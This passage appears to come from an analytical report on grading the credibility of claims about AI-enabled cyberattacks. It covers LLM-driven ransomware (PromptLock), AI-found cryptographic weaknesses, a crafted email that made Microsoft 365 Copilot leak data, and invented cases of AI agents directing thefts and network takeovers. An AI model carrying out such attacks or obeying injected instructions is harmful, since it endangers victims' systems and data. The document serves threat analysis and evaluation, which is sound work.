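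A demonstrated capability is still some evidence that attackers will use it. The strength of that evidence depends on what they would need to repeat the result. A criminal can easily copy an experiment that ran on a free model and an ordinary computer. An experiment that needed an unreleased model and $100,000 of computing is weaker evidence of near-term use.

### PromptLock

On 27 August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. The program sent hard-coded prompts to gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download for free. The model replied with short scripts, which PromptLock ran to list and inspect the victim's files, copy some out and encrypt them. A function for destroying data seemed unfinished.

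ESET had found the PromptLock samples on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning. In its research post (2025), ESET said it had not seen PromptLock in any attack and thought it was a proof of concept or a work in progress. In its press release, ESET also called it a proof of concept, but added that the threat it represented was "very real".

PromptLock turned out to be a research prototype from New York University. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that the confusion arose because the research team had uploaded it. Md Raz, a doctoral candidate, and colleagues had built it for the paper *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) to test whether a language model could run an attack from the first search of a computer to the ransom note.

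In a correction dated 3 September, ESET said that the researchers had contacted it and that their prototype closely resembled the samples, which supported its belief that PromptLock was a proof of concept. It also insisted that its findings "remain valid" and that this was still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned of PromptLock's origin two days after its announcement. If so, the company waited about five days to correct its post.

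ESET's claim about capability held up, and ESET had never said the program had been used. But the word "ransomware" was misleading, because most people would take it to mean a criminal's tool. ESET can defend the label if any program able to encrypt files for ransom counts, but "prototype" in the headline would have misled fewer people. The seven file hashes ESET published couldn't have prevented the mistake, because they identify the files and not the people who wrote them.

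Raz's team built the prototype without persistence (staying on a machine after a restart), movement to other machines or advanced ways of avoiding detection. A gang attacking a large company would usually need all three. But the attack worked with modest downloadable models, so a criminal copying it would not have needed an account that an AI company could close.

Anyone who took the correction to mean that AI-run ransomware was a fantasy was wrong within a year.

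| Claim about ransomware run by a language model | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Capability: it works in a test | The New York University prototype, 2025 |
| Use: someone has attacked with it | The operation documented in July 2026 |
| Prevalence: it is common | No reliable count |

### HAWK and the code anyone can run

HAWK was an experimental digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it was a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000.

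Others can check Anthropic's attack on HAWK without trusting the company, because it released the code. The attack uses a previously unexploited symmetry in HAWK's mathematics. According to The Hacker News (2026), the code should recover a secret key in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. A university with such a server can generate a key, run the code and see whether it recovers the secret.

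HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). The withdrawal is strong confirmation of the weakness, because the designers knew the scheme best and had strong reasons to defend it. Leiden University also acknowledges the weakness in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

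The released code breaks only HAWK-256, the smallest version. For the larger versions, experts can check the mathematics but can't confirm the attack simply by running it. "Halved" refers to strength in bits, the measure cryptographers usually use, and each bit doubles the attacker's work. Cutting a strength of 128 bits to 64 makes an attack about 18 billion billion times easier, which is disastrous for a proposed standard, though an attack at that level would still be expensive.

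Claude's share of the work is harder to confirm. Running the code doesn't show who thought of it, and Leiden University writes only that an AI model "helped uncover" the weakness. Confirming Claude's share would require the records of the 60 hours. Because no one had deployed HAWK, the result is evidence only of capability.

Anthropic published a second result at the same time, which made an attack on a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES-128 between 200 and 800 times faster. The weakened form has seven rounds of scrambling instead of the full ten. The headline "AI makes attack on AES 800 times faster" would be accurate, but nearly every reader would wrongly think it meant the full cipher.

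### The PHP patches

Publishers can't always release the code that proves their claim. In October 2026, security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. Publishing a working attack immediately would have endangered those sites.

The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) that PHP's maintainers shipped emergency fixes on 21 October. Volunteers and companies don't rush to repair software on that scale for an imaginary flaw, and programmers can compare the code before and after the fixes to see what was wrong. The patches therefore confirm that the flaws existed and that the maintainers thought them serious. They don't show whether the researchers needed AI to find the flaws.

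News of the flaws leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes widespread fear that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before they were fixed, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, among others, temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the patches, SC Media UK published *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The confirmed exploitation was against decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. This shows that someone had working attack code and was looking for targets, but not that any real website had been compromised or that the attackers had used AI.

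The warning led people to patch quickly and take sites offline, which would reduce attacks if the danger was real. The week without a mass attack could therefore mean either that the warning was exaggerated because the flaws were hard to exploit, or that the precautions worked. To tell which, a grader could look at websites that didn't patch. If attackers left those alone too, the danger was probably smaller than people feared.

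### METR's confidential review

Sometimes a company won't publish its evidence but will show it to an outsider. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The assessment concerns the speed of AI progress rather than attacks, but a lab could have its misuse reports reviewed in the same way.

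METR saw internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

Readers know that a competent outsider looked at private data and reached a specific conclusion, but they can't repeat the analysis, and the estimate may not hold for less well-specified work. The reason for the redactions is also hard to assess, because information that would speed up a competitor is dangerous if faster progress is dangerous, but it is also commercially valuable, and Anthropic would want to hide it in either case.

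A confidential review deserves more weight if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the developer. METR has criticised Anthropic more harshly than a reviewer would if it mainly wanted to keep its access. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised an internal survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions. In November METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

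Graders also need to know who chose the evidence. Suppose a reviewer would endorse 90% of true claims. If the company picks the documents, the reviewer might also endorse 30% of false ones, because the company can withhold damaging material. The likelihood ratio is then 90/30, or 3, and an endorsement raises the probability of a claim from 50% to 75%. If the reviewer can ask for any document and interview staff, they might endorse only 5% of false claims. The ratio is then 18, and an endorsement raises the probability from 50% to about 95%.

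METR's earlier reviews show some useful practices. For a report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received the unredacted text and also reviewed the redactions in the public version. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark each place where a conclusion draws on non-public evidence, but says it did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. Readers could easily assume that a reviewer who saw the evidence had also approved of withholding it.

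### The undisclosed cryptographic weaknesses

On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, told operators of the country's most sensitive systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. It explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

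The best confirmation from outside the United States came between the two announcements. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He also said the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels.

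That sounds like how Curveball's stories passed from German to American intelligence, but a mathematician who is given a complete attack can check every step without relying on whoever supplied it, which isn't possible with testimony. If British mathematicians did this, their confirmation is nearly as good as a separate discovery, but if the NCSC was passing on an American assessment, its confirmation adds almost nothing. "Valid" suggests that somebody checked, but Whitehouse did not say who.

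It is also unclear whether the companies' separate work amounts to independent confirmation, because the statement doesn't say whether they found the same weaknesses. The same result from two teams would be strong evidence, but if they found different weaknesses, each finding has a single source. The companies are also withholding their exact discovery timelines, so outsiders can't tell whether one team could have heard about the other's work.

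The most important missing information is how severe the discoveries are. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that neither the companies nor the US government has disclosed whether the discoveries merely weaken the affected standards or break them completely. Everyone involved agrees that there is no immediate threat to the public. But the labs consulted the government closely on what to disclose, and Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe the two as coordinating to calm fears, so their assessments are only partly independent. The labs also had a reason to reassure the public, because some people were calling for limits on their cryptographic research.

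The organisations' actions are somewhat more informative. Anthropic and OpenAI moved the deadline for changing their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, which will be expensive if they carry it out. The NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems should move by the end of 2030. These decisions are compatible if the weakness matters mainly for long-lived secrets or unusually attractive targets.

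The computer scientist Steven Bellovin makes a similar point in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). The NSA worries that adversaries are recording encrypted messages now to decrypt in a few decades, and unlike most people, it has secrets to keep for 75 years or more. An attack that becomes practical in 2040 would be a serious problem for a spy agency in 2026 but a minor one for an online shop.

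A grader can therefore put a high probability on the claim that the labs found real weaknesses in cryptography now in use. Claims about which algorithms are affected, or how soon anyone could exploit the weaknesses, should get much lower grades. There is no public evidence that anyone has exploited them.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

The argument for withholding evidence is that attackers read reports too. They have used language models to turn patch notes into attack code, and full details would save them that work. Developers can often fix a software flaw in days, so a short delay in publishing does little harm, but replacing cryptography across the internet takes years. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting, and notes that Anthropic shared a different set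 of findings privately before publishing them.

Those findings, published on 30 November, concerned lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. They have no practical use without an impossibly large quantum computer. But they appeared two days before the NSA's warning, and the NSA did not say what its warning was about, so many people assumed the two were connected. The labs later had to explain that the two were unrelated.

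Readers who wanted to know more had to interpret the NSA's wording. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the algorithms the agency still recommended that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of today's internet traffic, were "likely broken or significantly weaker". Bellovin also concluded that some curves were at risk, and that the labs had probably made no progress against RSA, an older method that the NSA still accepts with long enough keys. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed. In a post quoted by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, he told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. According to Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, he then retreated to advising people to follow the NSA's guidelines.

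Valsorda also inferred that the main post-quantum standards were unaffected, and the labs confirmed this three days later. This supports this kind of close reading, but it doesn't confirm the inference about elliptic curves. Valsorda's argument that the attack needs no quantum computer is weaker, because it relies on the NSA's phrase "significant threat", which the agency applied to the discoveries together with existing concerns about quantum computers.

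Johnson reports that people online speculated that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. The people who could correct such guesses mostly can't speak publicly. Soghoian's (2026) understanding, in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, is that those who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access if they go public.

Keeping the method secret seems well justified, because it is what an attacker most needs. Keeping the names of the algorithms secret is harder to defend once the official advice contains hints about them. A foreign intelligence service can interpret the NSA's recommendations at least as well as Valsorda can, but a hospital's IT manager probably can't. Confirming that an attack is practical might encourage a rival state to spend more on finding it, so even a plain statement of severity carries some risk. But without such a statement,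 the IT manager can't tell whether to replace equipment this month or at the next upgrade.

### What a publisher can release instead

A lab can often prove that a cryptographic attack works without explaining how. Outsiders could create a key pair, challenge the lab to recover the private key from the public one, and compare the result with their own copy. A lab that had learned to factor very large numbers, the problem on which RSA's security probably depends, could publish the factors, and anyone could check them by multiplying. If the full attack still takes too much computation to run, the lab could break a smaller key faster than any known method allows. A public challenge reveals which algorithm is affected, so a lab that wants to hide this would have to demonstrate the attack to cryptographers bound to secrecy.

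Those cryptographers should be free to publish their names, what they saw, what they asked for and didn't get, and whether they agree with the lab. They could answer the questions about severity within fixed limits, such as by saying whether an attack would cost thousands of dollars or billions. A government that confirms a finding can help by saying whether its own experts checked the work. The same arrangement would suit a misuse report that leaves out indicators of compromise to protect an investigation.

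A lab can also commit itself to a finding before revealing it, by publishing a hash of the full report. Changing even a comma would change the hash, so when the lab releases the text, anyone can confirm that it is the version the lab had on the earlier date. The hashed file needs to include some random characters, because if it contained only the name of an algorithm, an attacker could hash every likely name and look for a match. A hash doesn't show that the report is correct, and a dishonest lab could publish hashes of several contradictory reports and later reveal whichever looked best. Labs should therefore state how many hashes they have published and what each one concerns.

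Finally, the publisher can set a date for releasing the rest of the evidence, or name an event that will trigger the release, such as the replacement of a certain share of vulnerable systems. Readers could then treat a low grade as provisional and know when to revisit it. Anthropic and OpenAI's statement gives neither a date nor a triggering event.

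## Writing the grade

A grade like C3 is quick to read, but it doesn't show someone who disagrees where the grader went wrong. Pages of notes can show this but take much longer to read. The grading record proposed below fits on one page and has twelve fields, and it gives a probability and the reasoning behind it. Researchers have tested several of its parts separately, sometimes with discouraging results, but nobody has tested the whole record. It may be too slow for a busy team, or no more accurate than the Admiralty Code.

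| Field | What the grader writes | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence that later evidence could show to be false | A survey's 84% of victims became 84% of attacks in the headline |
| Kind | Incident, share, growth rate, attribution, capability or forecast | PromptLock was a university prototype, but "ransomware" suggested a criminal's tool |
| First source | Who made the observation | Four news items about one survey can look like four sources |
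| Access | What the source could and could not see | AI seldom leaves a trace in a victim's network |
| Interests | Which result the source would prefer, noted before reading the findings | Industry-sponsored medical studies report favourable results more often |
| Method | How the source decided that AI was involved, and in how many cases | The withdrawn MIT paper labelled whole gangs as AI users |
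| Outside inspection | Who else can see the evidence, and whether anyone has looked | Anyone could have added up the MIT paper's columns, yet the figure circulated for months |
| Independent confirmations | A number that leaves out anything derived from the first source | Almost 100 reports on Iraq's weapons came from Curveball alone |
| Probability | Starting probability, likelihood ratio, result and range | Army officers took "possibly true" to mean anything from 40% to 80% |
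| Confidence | Low, moderate or high, with reasons | A 50% can rest on good evidence or on almost none |
| What would change the grade | The evidence that would raise or lower it | A list of tasks could settle whether AI did 80 to 90% of the work in the GTG-1002 campaign |
| Review date | A date, and the version of any model involved | Doubts about AI-run attacks that were fair in 2025 were out of date a year later |

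Each claim needs its own record. Before recording a percentage, the grader should usually rewrite it as a threshold that could affect a decision, such as "AI featured in more than half of attacks". An exact figure such as 62% is almost certainly wrong, and nobody needs that much precision.

The "kind" field guards against mistaking a demonstration for an attack that harmed someone, a mistake that even careful researchers can invite. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents and notes separately whether anybody suffered harm. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. Their paper has "real-world exploit" in its title, but the registry lists the event as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. The grader can also note what AI did, using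 the categories in Sophos' *A double-edged bleeding edge*: producing something that a person then used, helping while the attack was running, or carrying out the attack itself. Sophos points out that a 300% rise in "AI-related incidents" means nothing if the count mixes chatbot-written phishing emails with coding agents that install compromised software by accident.

Counting confirmations takes more work than it seems to. Kumar's team found that 115 of its 602 candidate entries, nearly a fifth, duplicated others.

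American intelligence agencies have disagreed about what separates low confidence from moderate, so the record uses a rule. Confidence is high if a competent outsider has inspected the evidence and somebody has tested how often the method goes wrong, moderate if only one of these is true, and low if neither is. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for rating AI agents, has a similar rule. Judges rate a safeguard's strength, but the source of the supporting quotation determines the level of evidence, so a strong safeguard that appears only in the documentation gets the top rating with nearly the lowest level of evidence. This kind of rule is crude, but two graders using it should usually reach the same answer, and neither can raise the confidence just because the claim sounds right.

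Written reasons take time to produce, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives them for 780 scores. Each score has a quotation, an explanation and a suggestion for improvement.

### One number or two scales

Samet, who wanted to replace the Admiralty Code's two scales with a single probability, also asked the officers which rating they would rather know. All but two chose the information's accuracy over the source's reliability.

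*If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes the closest thing to a field trial. In January 1976, the US Defense Intelligence Agency began printing percentages beside its judgements, along with a letter from A to C for its confidence in the source material. It then asked 750 readers for their opinions, and 128 replied. Most of them liked the percentages, but few were enthusiastic about the letters, so the agency kept only the percentages.

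The readers' answers favour a single number, but only weakly, because just 17% of them replied and they said what they liked, which may not be what would have helped them. A one-letter grade also conveys very little. A sentence such as "This company sells a product against the threat it describes" might have been more useful.

There is a better reason to write down more than the final probability. Sable and Dickson (1976), in *The Analysis of Credibility and Consistency in Intelligence Data*, a study for the US Air Force, consider two independent reports of the same fact. The first alone would bring an analyst to 75%, and the second alone to 80%. If the analyst started at even odds, the two reports have likelihood ratios of 3 and 4:

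1 × 3 × 4 = 12

Odds of 12 to 1 are a probability of 92%. But suppose the analyst had started at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Reaching 75% from there takes a ratio of 12, and reaching 80% takes a ratio of 16:

1/4 × 12 × 16 = 48

That is 98%, so a colleague who receives only the figures 75% and 80% can't combine them correctly. The record gives one probability for the claim, along with the starting probability and the ratio, and describes the source in words.

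### Words or numbers

*Quantifying Uncertainty into Numerical Probabilities for the Reporting of Intelligence* (Brown and Shuford, 1973), written for the research institute RAND, lists the advantages of expressing uncertainty in numbers. The most important is that people can score them against what happens. If a team gives 70% to a hundred claims and 40 prove true, it knows it has been too credulous. It can't check a grade of "possibly true" this way. Brown and Shuford also thought numbers would direct attention to events that people can later confirm.

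The usual objection to percentages is false precision. Several analysts in the 1976 trial warned that a percentage could suggest more exactness than the data, or an analyst's hunch, could support. Marchio says the practice ended largely because the officials who had pushed for it left. But Don Mathis, an analyst who had written some of the reports, blamed poor training and the failure to track whether judgements proved accurate. An agency that uses percentages without checking their accuracy risks false precision for little benefit.

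When asked what form a single scale should take, 18 of Samet's officers chose words and numbers together, 11 chose numbers alone and 8 chose words alone. The record uses the form the 18 chose, with a term from ICD 203, the American intelligence directive, followed by a rounded percentage and a range, as in "Likely: 70% (40–85%)".

### The method or the source's history

Medicine's GRADE system starts from how researchers did their studies, while half of an Admiralty grade depends on who is reporting. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review, applies GRADE to research on how AI systems divide work between models. Its descriptive findings started at high certainty, but its comparisons of performance started at low and all finished at low or very low. Those ratings may well be right, but they are too similar to help readers choose between the comparisons. Most claims about real attacks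 would also be rated low or very low.

Starting from a source's history works badly when the source is new. In *Current Approaches to Automated Information Evaluation*, Ulicny, Matheus and colleagues object that NATO's standard treats all new sources as equally suspicious, and that if every item is rated F6, no conclusions can be drawn from any of them. Even long-established vendors are often new to reporting on AI threats.

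It seems best to weigh the method and the source according to the kind of claim. For a percentage, a growth rate or a test result, the grader should look at the method first, because a survey whose respondents didn't know the answer is unreliable even if its publisher has a good reputation. For a single incident, the method may be no more than one team's reading of some logs, so the team's access and past accuracy matter more. The drawback of this flexibility is that two graders may weigh the same facts differently.

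### Recording "cannot be judged"

*Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) reproduces a table of source grades with a note warning readers not to count an F against the source. Samet worried that F and 6 gave analysts "an easy way out" of difficult evaluations.

Other schemes separate missing evidence from bad evidence. *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026), which grades the evidence that a person has learned something while using AI, uses a 0 when the evidence on record is inadequate, though the person may still have the ability, and a U when the reviewer couldn't get the evidence needed to give a score. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) proposes that people who report incidents mark each entry as known, estimated or unknown. If graders mark each field this way, one gap doesn't make the whole claim an F6.

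Every "not judged" entry in the grading record includes a reason and a date for trying again. The reason may be that nobody has looked yet, that somebody looked and found no basis for a judgement, or that the source is withholding the evidence. The date makes it less tempting to use "not judged" to avoid grading a claim.

The probability needs no special code for a report the grader can't judge. Such a report has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a claim that began at 30% stays there instead of moving to the 50 that MISP assigns to a 6. If the grader also has no basis for a starting probability, the field stays blank, and software that sorts the records has to show the blank ones separately.

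### Three invented claims

The companies and events in this table are fictional.

| Field | Vendor survey | Lab's incident report | Reproduced research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Attackers used AI in more than half of the ransomware attacks that hit European factories in 2026 | An AI agent chose most of the steps in September's theft from a Canadian insurer | A certain free model can take over a ten-machine test network in at least half of its attempts |
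| Kind | Share of attacks | Single incident | Demonstrated capability |
| First source | Brackwater, a vendor | Orrery, an AI lab | A university team |
| Access | Victims' opinions | Instructions sent to its model, but not the insurer's network | The whole experiment |
| Interests | Sells email filters, so would prefer a high figure | Mixed: the report makes Orrery look vigilant and its model look dangerous | Would prefer a striking result |
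| Method | 62% of 600 victims said AI was involved | Analysts read the logs of one account | 26 successes in 40 attempts |
| Outside inspection | None; question wording unpublished | None | Code and results public; two teams have used them |
| Independent confirmations | 0 | 0 for the AI's part, though the insurer confirms the theft | 2, one of them partial |
| Probability | 25–75%, no single figure | Likely: 70% (40–85%) | Very likely: 90% (75–98%) |
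| Confidence | Low: nobody has inspected the answers or tested the method | Low: nobody else has read the logs or tested the analysts' judgement | High: outsiders have rerun the test and rebuilt it |
| What would change the grade | Investigators' findings on the same attacks | An outside review of the logs | A fault in the scoring program, which all three teams used |
| Review date | March 2027 | January 2027 | June 2027, or when a better free model appears |

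**The survey.** The grader starts at 40%, because AI is clearly common in attacks but nobody has counted it well. As with Proofpoint's survey, the result depends on the victims' error rates. Suppose they recognise AI in 70% of the attacks that involve it and wrongly suspect it in 50% of the others. If attackers used AI in 60% of the attacks, the survey would show 62%:

0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.62

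If they used it in only 20%, the survey would still show 54%:

0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.54

An error of a few points in the assumed rates would hide the difference, so the survey can barely separate the two cases. The grader gives it a ratio of 1.5. A starting probability of 40% is odds of 2 to 3:

2/3 × 1.5 = 1

That comes to 50%. If Brackwater had good evidence that victims rarely wrongly suspect AI, a result of 62% would be much more informative. A ratio of 5 would raise the claim to 77%.

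**The incident.** AI agents have run several documented attacks by now, but most thefts don't need one, so the grader starts at 30%. Suppose Orrery would publish this report in 60% of the cases where an agent had chosen most of the steps, and in 10% of the cases where one hadn't. The ratio is 6:

3/7 × 6 ≈ 2.6

Odds of 2.6 give a probability of 72%, which the grader rounds to 70%. If the wish to look vigilant makes a mistaken report twice as likely, the ratio falls to 3 and the probability to 56%. News articles based on Orrery's report would add no evidence, but a reviewer who could read any of the logs would add a good deal. If the reviewer's agreement had a ratio of 5, the odds would rise from 2.6 to about 13, a probability of 93%.

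**The research result.** The grader starts at 20%, because earlier free models had mostly failed at this task. The first paper has a ratio of 4. A second team ran the same code on the same network, which would expose invention or a lucky run but not a fault in the code, so it gets 3. A third team built its own network and wrote its own attack program, and gets 8:

1/4 × 4 × 3 × 8 = 24

The result of 96% assumes that errors in the three tests are independent. The three ratios multiply to 96, which means that a false claim would pass all three tests only about once in 96 times. But all three teams used the same scoring program. If the claim is false, there might be a 2% chance that a fault in that program produced all three results, for instance by counting half-finished break-ins as successes. The combined ratio then can't be higher than 50, and the answer can't be higher than 93%. If that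 chance is 5%, the limits are 20 and 83%. The grader therefore writes 90%. The 90% applies to a test network, and a claim that criminals are using the model would need a separate record.

### How far the assumptions move the answer

All these ratios are estimates, and so are the starting probabilities. The next table changes one of them at a time.

| Claim | Main estimate | Lower ratio | Higher ratio | Lower start | Higher start |
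|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey (start 40%, ratio 1.5) | 50% | Ratio 1: 40% | Ratio 5: 77% | Start 20%: 27% | Start 60%: 69% |
| Incident (start 30%, ratio 6) | 72% | Ratio 3: 56% | Ratio 12: 84% | Start 10%: 40% | Start 50%: 86% |
| Research (start 20%, ratio 96) | 96% | Ratio 12: 75% | Ratio 768: 99.5% | Start 10%: 91% | Start 40%: 98% |

For the incident, the starting probability matters more than the ratio. Two graders could agree about Orrery's report and still finish at 40% and 86% because they started with different estimates of how common such attacks are. If the record shows both the starting probability and the ratio, the graders can at least see where they disagree.

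Incident catalogues are a poor source for the starting probability because they don't reliably show how often things happen. In 24% of the 336 registry entries in which a generative AI agent acted, somebody suffered real harm. When Kumar and colleagues left out the ten websites that had supplied the most entries, the share rose to 40%. They warn against reading either figure as the risk of using an agent. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that two of the best-known catalogues compiled from news reports also include articles about general patterns and potential vulnerabilities, which aren't incidents. A grader with no good count should write down an estimate and label it as a guess.

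A single number is falsely precise when reasonable assumptions could put it on either side of the decision threshold. The record gives only a range for the survey, 25% to 75%, because that covers most of what a sensible person would have guessed without the survey, and 50% alone would look like a finding. A middle figure is useful for the incident, but the second digit of 72% isn't meaningful. For the research result, doubling all three ratios gives 99.5%, which is too high because hardly any set of experiments can rule out a shared mistake that well.

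### Other recent proposals

The recent proposal most similar to the record is for academic papers. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that authors who claim an advanced model is safe enough should list each such claim, its scope and the evidence needed to check it. If the evidence is public, the claim can carry full weight. If only a confidential panel has seen it, the claim gets strong but qualified support. If no outsider can see it, the claim may appear as background but can't justify releasing a model.

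The record's field for outside inspection serves a similar purpose, but the last rule would be dangerous for threat claims. A lab can delay releasing a model if it can't show anyone why the model is safe, but ignoring a government's warning of an imminent attack on a power station until the evidence is public could be disastrous. Secret evidence therefore lowers the confidence entered in the record, but the grader can still give the claim a high probability. Vishwarupe and colleagues have not tried their scheme either. They suggest starting with a checklist, then running a pilot on at most five papers in each conference cycle.

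Scales that measure sophistication or urgency can be mistaken for grades of credibility. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* sorts malware into five levels by how sophisticated its use of AI is. The GTG-1002 campaign gets a 4, and the company calls the case "highly contested", but someone who sees only the 4 won't know about the dispute. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) scores reports from 1 to 5 by urgency, with 1 the most urgent. A phishing campaign against a whole country scores 1 whether the report rests on server logs or on a rumour, and an analyst used to the Admiralty Code could take that 1 to mean "confirmed". Both scales are useful for deciding what to read first, so a team might keep them next to the record, under clearly different names.

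Even a label that concerns evidence can overstate how well a claim is supported. The agent registry rates 457 of its 487 entries "high-confidence". The rating depends largely on whether a link leads to the original source, and Kumar's team says it doesn't mean anyone has reproduced the finding. The second grader could also see the first grader's labels, so the check can't show how often two graders would agree independently.

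### Grading by language model

A team with hundreds of reports a week will want software to fill in the record. Researchers have tried several approaches, most of them designed for news or web pages.

One way to grade a claim is to look at how it is written. *A survey on automatic credibility assessment using textual credibility signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya and Leite, 2026) reviews systems that add up signals such as bias, subjective language and persuasion techniques. These systems might flag a sensational press release. They would have done little to reveal the main fault of the MIT ransomware paper, which was that its total covered only ten gangs.

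Another approach is to look at who cites whom. *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) scores documents by their citations, adjusted for age and author, and by whether other documents support their claims. The method is meant to protect automated systems from planted false reports, which are easy to write because attackers can copy the style of real ones. It improved accuracy on a standard collection of web searches, but the test on threat reports was only a proof of concept. Citations are also a risky guide in this field, because a figure that fifty articles have copied from one survey would look very well supported.

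A team can also ask a language model how reliable a source is. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) compared models' ratings of news outlets with those of human experts, and found that the models often relied on surface patterns in the text where a person would look for evidence. A fluent explanation does not rule this out. *AURA* (2025) describes a system that attributes attacks to known groups. A language model gave the system's written justifications an average of 8.87 out of 10 for fluency and 8.73 for coherence, but none of its four criteria was whether the attribution was right.

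Some tests are more demanding. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) gave models the same prompts several times to see whether the answers changed. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) altered details that shouldn't matter, such as a report's date, and flagged any answer that changed. Any team can run both checks on its own model in an afternoon, but a model that graded every report B2 would pass both. Researchers haven't properly tested, for either models or people, whether claims rated as likely prove true more often than claims rated as unlikely.

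The 2025 results also come from models that newer ones have since surpassed. This problem is common enough that *Frontier Lag* (2026) examined 18,574 publications to measure how far the models they tested were behind the best available. Current models may grade much better, but a team should check that on its own reports before relying on it.

For now, the safest tasks to give a language model are those a person can check quickly. *LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations* (Vincent, Shi and Fang, 2026) tested 13 models on finding and classifying the sources quoted in news stories, using 645 annotations that trained students had made in 43 articles. If a model names the wrong source, the grader will notice on opening the article. Finding a missing sample size, listing how a claim's wording changed between two versions, and multiplying the odds are also quick to check.

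The likelihood ratio is much harder to verify, because it depends on how a particular company behaves when it is wrong. A grader who writes down a ratio first can still use a model for a second opinion. If the report comes from an AI lab, the model should be from a different company, and preferably the grader should consult more than one, since a competitor's model might not be neutral either.

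## Running a grading practice and acting on grades

A team needs to review its grading records regularly to learn whether its grades are any good. American intelligence agencies have a routine for this that a ministry or a lab could copy on a small scale.

### Two graders and a calendar

Riehle describes how the US Defense Intelligence Agency has reviewed its finished analysis since about 2008. Every six months a board picks reports at random and assigns each report to two analysts from outside the division that wrote it. They score it separately, meet to settle their differences, and explain each score in writing. The agency releases only combined results, so the exercise doesn't turn into a judgement on individual authors.

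An office that grades threat claims can have two people fill in the grading record for the same claim without seeing each other's figures, then compare them. Trained raters often disagree, so the office should keep both original figures as well as the agreed one. If one grader wrote 30% and the other 75%, someone reading a file that shows only the agreed 55% can't tell that two informed people read the same evidence in opposite ways.

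Graders need to work separately because people find it hard to put aside a number they already have in mind. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* (Mandel, 2019) reanalysed a study in which five analysts first made their own forecasts, then read intelligence reports and estimated what probability each report conveyed. The analysts whose own forecasts were more accurate also found more accurate forecasts in the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five. They seem to have read their own opinions into the reports. Five people is a tiny sample, but the result is also a reason for graders to write down what probability a vendor's "increasingly likely" conveys when the claim is made, rather than try to work it out years later.

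Double grading doubles the work, so a small team might reserve it for a random fifth of its claims and for any claim that could lead to an expensive decision. Someone also has to be responsible for keeping the routine going. Riehle helped revive a similar programme for the Defense Department's counterintelligence analysts in 2011 and 2012, and it didn't last long after he left the post.

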